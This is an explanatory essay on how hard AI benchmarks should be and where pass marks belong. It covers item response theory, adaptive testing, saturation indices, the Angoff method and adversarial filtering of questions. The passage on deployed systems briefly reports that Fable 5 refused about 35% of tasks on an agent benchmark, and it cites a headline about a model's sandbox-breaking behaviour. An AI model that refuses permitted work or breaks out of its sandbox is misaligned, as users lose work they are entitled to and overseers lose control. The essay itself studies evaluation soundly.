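# How hard AI tests should be: setting benchmark difficulty and pass marks against current or future systems

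## What it means to set the difficulty of an AI test

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish a model's benchmark scores when they release it, and buyers compare the scores. Companies also use some test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to add safeguards first. For every such test, the builder decides how hard the tasks are, and the builder or someone else decides what score is good enough.

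The same model can look strong or weak depending on those choices. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It solved about 95% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and about 80% in the harder SWE-bench Pro, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents. It scored 64.5% with the help of tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, and 13.3% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, according to figures that the software vendor CodingFleet copied from Anthropic's announcement. If the pass mark (the score at which a result counts as a pass or triggers a decision) is 50%, the model fails only the Legal Agent Benchmark. If the pass mark is raised to 70%, the model also fails Humanity's Last Exam.

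Where a pass mark is set affects real decisions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a case from April 2026, when two developers had results from the same simulated cyberattack, TLO. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as "High" under its own criteria and introduced extra safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities, so the higher score did not trigger any action under it. Anthropic still limited the Mythos models to selected partners, as The Decoder reported, although no stated score required it to.

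Difficulty and pass mark still have to fit each other. The education researcher Gene Glass gave an example in *Standards and Criteria* (1976), a monograph on school testing. Two questions on a reading test measured the same narrow skill, recognizing the letters "ir" in a word read aloud. Among second-grade pupils, 56% picked out "firm" and 88% picked out "girl". A pass mark of 8 out of 10 would therefore be severe on a test made up of questions like the first and lenient on one made up of questions like the second.

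### The system under test, and the two ends of the scale

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Fable 5 was one in June 2026, and by November its successor Fable 5.2 had overtaken it. A deployed system is what users get, including any safety filters around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but only Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When those safeguards block a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

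Filters affect a test's difficulty because they can make an easy question impossible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step work, and handed over to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators compared two sets of results, one for tasks that Fable 5 answered alone and one that included the older model's contributions. Both sets are valid. A score for the deployed system describes what a customer will experience, while a score for the bare model is closer to what someone could do with it if the filters failed.

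A ceiling effect is the loss of information when nearly every system passes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 94.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 93.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, the same two models scored more than 20 points apart. Scores as close to the top as those on GPQA Diamond don't show whether the models are equally good at science or the questions are too easy to separate them. A floor effect is the same loss when nearly every system fails. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 2.1% and another model scored zero. A score of zero is equally consistent with coming close to finishing every task and with being unable to start one.

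*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Humanity's Last Exam seemed to have stagnated in the middle of 2026. Three Anthropic models scored between 63.6% and 65.0% with tools in September, in figures republished by the software company Vellum, and Mythos Preview had scored 64.7% in April. These models all came from one developer, so the example is imperfect. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, according to *全球最强 AI 模型*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, which suggests that the questions could still separate models.

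Akhtar and colleagues built an index of benchmark saturation and found that 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can also rate a benchmark as highly saturated when the leading models all have similarly low scores. The researchers add that saturation is not a defect when it reflects real mastery, because a valid test that every leading model passes still provides useful information.

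### Relative and fixed standards

Educational researchers ran into the ceiling effect long before AI researchers did. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing each man's score with those of earlier trainees. This suited the military, which had to fill a limited number of places with the best applicants. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, in which pupils worked through small steps and teachers revised the materials until almost everybody learned them. According to James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), nearly all the pupils then scored near the top, and teachers learned nothing from comparing one near-perfect score with another.

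In "Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes", a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, Glaser proposed a different way to read test scores rather than a harder test. A norm-referenced reading compares a test taker with other test takers. A criterion-referenced reading compares the test taker with a description of what he or she should be able to do, so it depends on what Glaser called an "absolute standard of quality" (quoted in Livingston's *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, 1980). For AI tests, the first reading uses a relative standard, defined by other systems' performance, and the second uses a fixed standard, set independently of that performance.

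Popham gives the example of a spelling test drawn from a list of 250 hard words. A pupil who gets 90% right has mastered about 90% of the list, however well the rest of the class did. The same score might put the pupil at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how the others scored. Both interpretations use the same test, and Popham insists that "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" properly describe interpretations of scores, not tests.

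Both readings are common in AI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its index of nine evaluations and places it well above the median of 40 for comparable models, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is a relative standing, and it will slip as newer models arrive even if Fable 5.2 never changes. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to using a population of models as the yardstick for this reason, and ties its scales to human performance instead. A fixed standard appears in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), where a composite security score of 80 or more clears a clinical machine-learning model for production and a score from 65 up to 80 clears it conditionally. (AILuminate, a benchmark of chatbot safety, mixes relative and fixed standards in one set of grades.)

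The mark of 80 comes partly from arithmetic. Resistance to one type of attack carries 35% of the weight, so a model with no resistance to it can score at most 65, which is too low to reach 80 but just enough for conditional approval. Glass found much looser reasoning among the testing specialists he talked to in the 1970s. One always set the mark at two-thirds because he considered himself a liberal, and another proposed 90% to show respect for excellence. Glass concluded that nobody could set such standards except arbitrarily.

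### The Angoff method

Test designers have developed procedures that at least make the judgment orderly. The best known is named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971 and credited it to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. Zieky and Perie lay out the steps in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*.

The organizers first choose judges, usually 10 to 15, who know the subject and the people taking the test. The judges then agree on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. The American Board of Radiology's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes a borderline radiologist as someone who practices safely and does well with typical cases but may struggle with rare ones. Next, each judge estimates the probability that the borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. Judges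 who dislike probabilities can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get it right. On a multiple-choice question, the estimate should not normally be lower than the probability of guessing the right answer at random.

Adding up a judge's estimates then gives that judge's pass mark. A judge who gives three questions 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 sets a pass mark of 1.8 out of 3. If two other judges arrive at 1.5 and 2.1, the pass mark for the test is the mean of the three totals, 1.8. The standard deviation of the totals, here 0.3, shows how far the judges disagree, and Ricker, in a review of the method, treats it as the error in the pass mark. When judges differ widely on a question, the highest and lowest usually explain their estimates, and then all the judges can revise theirs. On a test of realistic length, a borderline candidate should pass about half the time.

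The result is a fixed standard, since whether a candidate passes doesn't depend on how the others did. But Zieky and Perie argue that every pass mark still rests on a comparison with what people can do. Nobody, for example, would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes to count as proficient. They recommend checking the judges' estimates by showing them real results. They also partly concede Glass's premise, writing that no true pass mark exists for a perfect panel to discover and that different panels will set different marks. NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training text, records that other specialists resisted the charge of arbitrariness more directly. The Angoff method produces a mark that outsiders can trace back, question by question, to stated judgments.

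The method is harder to apply to AI. Examiners have met many barely competent radiologists, but it is much less clear what a barely adequate AI model is like, or whether judges could predict its mistakes. The same model can repair most of the software faults it is given and fail most legal tasks.

### What the test is for

A pass mark also depends on the decision it is used for. Zieky and Perie give the example of a university that may need different English scores from students entering the English and mathematics departments. The 1980 article *Standard setting issues and methods* likewise treats diagnosing pupils, certifying them and evaluating a teaching program as separate problems. AI tests have four main uses: comparing models, tracking progress, advising buyers, and deciding whether a model is safe to release. Each use may require a different level of difficulty.

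Most benchmarks are meant to compare systems, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). Comparison works best when the difficulty of the tasks lies between the abilities of the systems being compared, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of a discriminating question. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, met this condition in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Such a comparison doesn't need a pass mark, because the result is the order of the scores.

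To track progress, the same tasks have to stay informative as models change. They therefore need to cover a wide range of difficulty, from tasks that today's models can do easily to tasks that none can yet do.

A buyer may not care about the frontier. A firm that wants invoices sorted, for example, needs a test with tasks like its own and a pass mark that reflects the errors it can tolerate. Once a model reaches that mark, price and speed matter more than extra points. Artificial Analysis publishes both alongside its scores. Fable 5.2 took 44.1 minutes per task on its index, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models, and cost $26.54 per task.

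When a test informs a release decision, its difficulty should depend on the harm in question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Neither judgment depends on how rival models score. Such tests can be easy on purpose. In a rule-out test, for example, failure counts as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A hard test leaves the decision open if no pass mark is stated. Discussing the next version's biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would cross it.

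### Current models or future ones

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes the main argument for fitting a test to current systems. A question is most informative about frontier models when its difficulty is close to what they can do, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong does not distinguish between them. Questions far beyond the frontier are also expensive, because few experts can write them and, under the paper's assumptions, the cost rises faster than the difficulty. On this view, builders should design tests for existing systems and plan to replace questions as they stop distinguishing between models. Akhtar and colleagues similarly recommend refreshing benchmarks periodically and setting rules in advance for revising or retiring them.

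One reason to aim a test at future systems is that tests go out of date quickly. Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, within eighteen months of its introduction. Esposito and Zhang call the resulting cycle of replacement a "benchmark treadmill", though they propose a protected and continually renewed pool of questions rather than a test built far ahead. A test matched to today's models may be out of date by the time its builders have written it, checked the answers and persuaded others to adopt it. When a test is replaced, scores on the old and new questions are not directly comparable. A harder test yields little information at first, but it can measure several generations of models on one scale, and it is ready when a developer has to make a decision about a model built after the questions were written.

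## How much a question tells you about a model

The case for matching a test to current systems depends on the idea that a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to a model's ability. Esposito and Zhang assume this, and add that a question becomes useless if models have already seen the answer. Item response theory, which examiners have long used for school and licensing tests, gives a formula for when a question is most useful and how much less a badly matched question tells you.

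Item response theory is a statistical model that places question difficulty and test-taker ability on one scale. Its two-parameter version gives the probability of a correct answer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The model's ability, θ (theta), and the question's difficulty, b, are in the same units. The question's discrimination, a, is how steeply P rises as ability passes the difficulty. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, that chance is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 95% for a model three units above it.

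The units mean little without a reference group of test takers. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a scale built on the answers of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students, with the average student close to 0. On that scale, the strongest of 38 language models scored 2.25 and the weakest scored −0.79.

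Researchers can't observe θ, a or b directly, so they estimate them together from a table showing which models answered which questions correctly. If strong models usually pass a question and weak ones usually fail it, the question gets a high value of a. If every model fails a question, the table shows only that it is too hard for those models, and b could be almost anywhere above their values of θ.

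### Information and the length of a test

The information in a question measures how much one answer narrows down the estimate of a model's ability. It depends on how quickly P changes with ability, because a question can't separate two models if the better one is no more likely to pass it. It also depends on how much chance there is in each answer, which for a right-or-wrong question is the variance P(1−P). Information is the squared slope of the curve divided by that variance. The slope is aP(1−P), so the information is a²P(1−P).

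With a = 1, a question gives at most 0.25 units of information, at a pass rate of 50%. The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. One hundred questions that a model passes half the time therefore give 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for other pass rates.

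| Pass rate | Information per question | Standard error from 100 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 119 |
| 85% or 15% | 0.1275 | 0.28 | 196 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.0475 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | about 1.0 | 2,525 |

Questions that models pass about half the time separate them better than questions they nearly always pass, even though scores near the ceiling vary less by chance. On 100 questions, the standard error of a score is 5 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and about 2 points at 95%. But the gap between models shrinks faster than the noise. If two models differ by half a unit of ability, their expected scores differ by about 12 points on questions pitched midway between them, but by 2.4 points on questions that both pass about 95% of the time.

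A builder who misjudges a question's difficulty somewhat loses little, because information falls to half its maximum only at pass rates of about 15% and 85%, as Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. Doubling a question's discrimination, a, quadruples the information it gives when difficulty and ability match, but also narrows the range of abilities over which it is useful. When ability is two units away from difficulty, a question with a = 2 gives about 0.07 units of information, while one with a = 1 gives 0.105. The questions that best separate today's models may therefore lose their value soonest as models improve.

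This analysis assumes that answers are independent once ability is taken into account. If 20 questions come from one template, a model that has learned the trick will pass all 20, so they provide much less information than 20 separate questions. The analysis also assumes that all the questions measure a single ability, which is more plausible within one subject than across software repair and legal work.

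### When a test is too hard

Under the formula, a question that a model passes 5% of the time is exactly as uninformative as one it passes 95% of the time, so a test can be too hard for the same reason that it can be too easy. One benchmark can have both faults. For example, the item-by-item results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page include questions with a solve rate of zero and one with a rate of 100%.

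Guessing makes hard multiple-choice questions worse still. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a three-parameter model that adds a floor, c, for the chance that a weak model gets the answer right anyway:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, the guessing parameter c might be 0.25. If a model would pass a hard question only 5% of the time without guessing, and the discrimination parameter a is 1, allowing for guessing cuts the question's information from 0.0475 to about 0.006, because most correct answers are now luck. An easy question that the model would pass 95% of the time without guessing still gives about 0.035, nearly six times as much. Guessing also raises the most informative pass rate from 50% to about 68%. Builders of multiple-choice tests should therefore worry more about making questions too hard than too easy.

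Ndzomga tested the effect of difficulty on eight benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out many steps with software tools. Ndzomga used earlier agents' results to choose tasks by difficulty, then compared how agents ranked on those tasks with how they ranked on the whole benchmark. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved gave an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the same number of random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest tasks. Keeping only the tasks in the 30% to 70% range cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on the seven benchmarks where this method was usable.

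The easiest tasks did almost as well as the middle band, at 0.89. This is consistent with the theory because several of these benchmarks were so hard that their easiest tasks were of middling difficulty. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, the two selections shared only 14% of their tasks, and the middle band did clearly better. The method failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, because only about four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle band.

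These correlations probably overstate how well tasks of intermediate difficulty rank agents. The comparison is with the ranking from the full set of tasks, which intermediate tasks already largely determine, because tasks that every agent passes or fails cannot affect the order. The poor result for the hardest tasks is still useful evidence, since those tasks also counted toward the full ranking.

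Tasks of intermediate difficulty are good for ranking agents but poor for estimating their scores, because an agent's pass rate on them may be well above or below its pass rate on the whole benchmark. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues note in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) that a random sample has no such bias. They did somewhat better than random sampling on many benchmarks by spreading the sample across types of task. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, 100 of the 500 tasks gave a score within 0.8 percentage points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. To find failures for engineers to study, they had a separate language model judge which tasks were hard. On the same benchmark, 53% of the tasks selected this way exposed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks.

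Choosing questions only for their information tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes the full score harder to recover, according to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026). The paper proposes drawing tasks from every band of difficulty in proportion to the band's size, and using information only to choose within each band. Selecting questions carefully can also bring only a small gain over choosing them at random. In *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026), random subsets of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had an average error of 3.9% across six subset sizes, compared with 3.3% for TinyBenchmarks, an established method for choosing representative questions.

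### Adaptive testing

No fixed set of questions can suit every model on a leaderboard. If the questions match the strongest models, the weakest fail nearly all of them. Adaptive testing avoids this problem by choosing questions separately for each model. The program starts with an estimate of the model's ability, often the middle of the scale, and gives the model a question of about that difficulty. A correct answer raises the estimate and a wrong one lowers it. The program then picks an unused question with high information at the new estimate, and repeats the process until the standard error is small enough.

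Li and colleagues applied this procedure to five public benchmarks. Using answers from more than 3,000 models, they first discarded questions that nearly all the models got right and questions whose results did not correlate with overall performance. They then estimated the difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor of each remaining question. At each step, their system, ATLAS, picks at random from the five most informative questions to avoid overusing the same few. Each test has between 30 and 500 questions.

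On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 questions left after the filtering, ATLAS needed an average of 41. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 by an average of 0.157 units, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The advantage was smaller on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, with an error of 0.155 for 70 adaptive questions and 0.167 for 100 random ones. Converting abilities back into percentage scores nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy, so most of the benefit of ATLAS is that it needs fewer questions. On HellaSwag the errors were 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random sample, and on TruthfulQA the random sample was slightly more accurate.

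Ability estimates can also separate models with the same percentage score. Two models each got 83.3% on WinoGrande, but ATLAS estimated their abilities at 1.2 and 0.6. The stronger model did better on the harder questions, which counted for more because on this benchmark they also had higher discrimination. To check whether such differences were noise, Li and colleagues randomly split each benchmark in half and compared the model rankings from the two halves. On WinoGrande the correlation between halves was 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for raw accuracy, though on HellaSwag the two measures were almost equally stable.

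An adaptive test still needs questions of suitable difficulty. Zheng and colleagues used a bank of 2,815 medical questions whose difficulties ranged from −1.11 to 1.44. OpenAI's o1, whose estimated ability was 2.25 on the same scale, was above all of them and answered 91% of the bank correctly. It needed 73 questions to reach the required precision, while models with close to the average student's ability needed about 23. The mean across all 38 models was 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank, and the ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The researchers report that the adaptive test reproduced the full ranking exactly, which is hard to believe because the stopping rule allowed a standard error of 0.3 and many models next to each other in the ranking were less than 0.05 apart.

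In their simulation, the adaptive method needed 58 questions on average to reach the same precision that random selection reached with 89. Most of the cut from 2,815 questions to a few dozen therefore came from accepting a less precise score, and matching the difficulty to the test taker required about a third fewer questions than random selection.

The savings are largest when a tester wants only a rough ranking. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes an adaptive method that used 2% of the full evaluation budget and ordered about seven in eight pairs of models correctly, more than random sampling did. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) applies the same information formula to agents, where a task costs far more to run than a single question.

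Adaptive testing can also become less accurate as its difficulty estimates age. Li and colleagues estimated the parameters for ARC, a science benchmark, from models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126. The estimates remained usable but were less accurate for the newer models, which testers usually most want to measure. Because each model answers different questions, comparisons between models depend on those estimates being right, as do comparisons between separate tests placed on one scale.

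### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

If models keep improving and the questions stay the same, pass rates drift towards 100% and the results eventually provide almost no information about the models. Akhtar and colleagues looked for this in published results. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules, public documentation and up-to-date results. They added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches, for example to include more multilingual tests, and ended with 60.

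Their saturation index compares the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are identical, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the gap grows relative to SE, S falls towards 0. The researchers call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Of the 29 benchmarks that reached 0.7, 14 reached 0.9.

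Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, with high saturation in 42.9% of those released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. After adjusting for age, they found no significant association between citation counts and saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests were about equally saturated. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

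Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because more questions can reveal smaller differences between models and partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of questions. If the best score is 92% and the fifth-best is 90%, the index is about 0.98 for a test of 100 questions and 0.46 for a test of 100,000. A regression of this index on test size will therefore find an effect even if larger tests don't slow the convergence of scores.

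The study found no difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, and the researchers conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. They argue that developers can learn the style and content of a test without seeing its questions. That may be true, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a protective effect. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated about one time in 16, so even if secrecy protected all four completely, the result would barely stand out from chance.

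### Testing the index

The index uses a larger standard error than usual. An ordinary calculation divides the variance by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide it by the square root of that number, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. They do this because benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and dividing by the full number would make the largest ones look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores.

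This choice has a large effect on individual results. For scores of 92% and 90% on 1,000 questions, the default setting gives an SE of 0.072, an R of 0.28 and an index of about 0.93, which is very high saturation. Counting every question fully gives an SE of 0.013, an R of 1.56 and an index of about 0.09, which the researchers' scale classes as low.

Full counting isn't obviously better. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five questions. The published index is 0.92, but with full counting it would be about 0.14, which counts as low saturation. Part of the problem is where the label thresholds are set. By the usual statistical test, two scores are indistinguishable when R is below 1.96, which corresponds to an index above about 0.02, so a benchmark can have a "low" index even when the test can't separate its top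 models.

Akhtar and colleagues address the concern about settings with a sensitivity analysis. When they switched from the default to full counting, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92. Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though they report that most of the others moved only to a neighbouring one. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated, because the figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the default setting.

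The index takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it also doesn't distinguish high scores from low ones. If five models all score 1%, the index is 1. Scores of 10% and 8% give the same value as 92% and 90%, because the formula treats successes and failures symmetrically, as the formula for question information does.

The researchers respond by classing such cases as stagnation, including LiveBench, a regularly updated test whose index is 0.99 although the top models score only about 79%. Stagnation can also end. In a presentation of the study, Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a test that began to separate models again after a technical breakthrough. The distinction is sound, but readers can make it only from the scores, not from the index, so the 29 may include benchmarks that were too hard for the leading models as well as benchmarks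 that were too easy.

A saturated test may still be enough for a pass-or-fail decision if models have saturated it through mastery, which Akhtar and colleagues count as progress. Suppose the pass mark corresponds to an ability of 0 and a model's ability is 3. On 100 questions of difficulty 0, with discrimination a = 1, the model answers about 95% correctly. The standard error is nearly 0.5, too large to rank the model against a close rival, but the estimate is still about six standard errors above the pass mark. A test for a pass-or-fail decision has to measure models near the pass mark precisely, so its questions should be set at that level even if the best models are far above it.

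## Choosing questions that current models get wrong

Test builders can find harder questions by running a current model on a pool of candidates and keeping only the ones it answers wrongly. This is called model-based filtering, and the model used is the filter model. HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which both appeared in the adaptive-testing experiments, used versions of this method. It takes little work, and nobody has to guess which questions models will get wrong. But it guarantees only that the filter model failed each question. It doesn't show how far the questions are beyond the model's ability, or whether the answer key (the list of answers that a benchmark counts as correct) is right.

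### Two ways to filter

AFLite, an algorithm from 2020, removes easy questions from an existing set. It tests the filter model indirectly, by checking whether simple classifiers can work out the answers from the filter model's internal representation of each question. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted the algorithm so that it could filter a test set without training on it. Their version has five steps:

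1. Train the filter model on a small share of the training questions, then use it to turn every other question into a list of numbers.
2. Split the training questions at random many times. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part, using only the lists of numbers, and have it predict the answers to the other part and to all the test questions.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
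4. Remove the test questions whose score reaches a threshold, along with a limited number of the most predictable training questions.
5. Repeat with the questions that are left, and stop when a round removes too few training questions or the training set has shrunk to a target size.

With a threshold of 0.75 and 100 predictions per question, for example, a test question is removed if at least 75 of its predictions are correct. In most of the experiments, the first round alone removed more than half of the test questions.

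The alternative is to have people write new questions and see at once whether a model answers them correctly, trying again whenever it does. ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, was built this way in three rounds. Writers tested their questions on the language model BERT-Large in the first round and on the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the next two. The researchers trained each new round's model on the questions from earlier rounds. Writing questions this way takes much more work than AFLite because people have to write every one, but it isn't limited to questions that already exist.

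### Effects on scores and rankings

Phang and colleagues ran an early systematic study of whether filtering is fair to the models later scored on the filtered data. They used 18 models to filter four datasets, then scored all 18 on each filtered version. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

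Filtering made the tests harder for almost every model, and stronger filter models made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After the strongest model filtered it, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell less on the two common-sense tests, where most models stayed well above chance. The exceptions were the weakest models, which did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the filter models got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a weak model keeps the questions on which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer, and that other weak models depend on the same shortcuts.

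The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter model, especially when a strong model filtered MNLI or SNLI. This is partly a floor effect, because when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places. The researchers therefore suggest that filtering either distorts comparisons between models or leaves the test too hard to support them, and both would make the filtered test unreliable for ranking models.

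A bias against particular models is harder to explain as noise. When the filter model and the test taker came from the same pretrained model, the test taker usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The researchers had trained the two copies separately, so a shared origin was enough to cause the drop. They saw signs of the same bias in ANLI. On the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model that the question writers had been trying to beat, scored well below it. The researchers had only a few datasets of hand-written questions to study, so they drew weaker conclusions about these than about AFLite.

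The researchers also looked at how far people agreed on the answers. Five crowdworkers had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and the label that at least three of them chose became the answer key. The questions that AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement. Those that remained had lower agreement, which fell further as the filter models got stronger. Some of the remaining questions may be hard enough for careless people to get wrong, and others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. An accuracy score gives a three-to-two vote the same weight as a unanimous one, so they suggest collecting more labels for disputed questions and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

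They thought a varied panel of filter models might spread the harm more evenly, though it would cost more to run. The panel wouldn't fix the disagreement problem, which appeared no matter which model did the filtering.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, used a panel of AI models to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam. The organizers asked specialists to write questions with short answers that a computer could check. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question they accepted.

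*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how the organizers filtered questions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each question before it was submitted. o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted the questions without images. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess.

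Question writers for Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly went to expert reviewers. The attempts probably include several versions of some questions. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options. The exam combines both kinds of filtering, since writers could adjust their questions until the models failed and the organizers discarded those the models still answered correctly.

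Review reduced the 13,000 questions to about 6,000 candidates. The January 2025 abstract describes a first release of 3,000 questions. Between then and April, when they settled on 2,500, the organizers paid outsiders to report errors and removed the questions with confirmed faults. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) explains how they also used models to find questions whose answers were too easy to look up. If a model with web search got a question right and a model without it got the question wrong, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find online. The organizers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

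On the final set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to filter the questions, so their scores had to be low. The scores were above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly and no chance on another 80. Removing the questions it gets right on one run cuts about 10 and leaves 90. On a second run it gets about 5 of those 90 right, a score of nearly 6%, although its ability hasn't changed.

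Guessing also makes the scores harder to interpret. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed blindly on those and got everything else wrong would score up to 4.8% on average. Three of the four filter models scored less than that. The organizers acknowledge in the *Nature* paper that the low scores are partly by design, and they warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". By that standard, the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at launch is weak evidence about which model was better.

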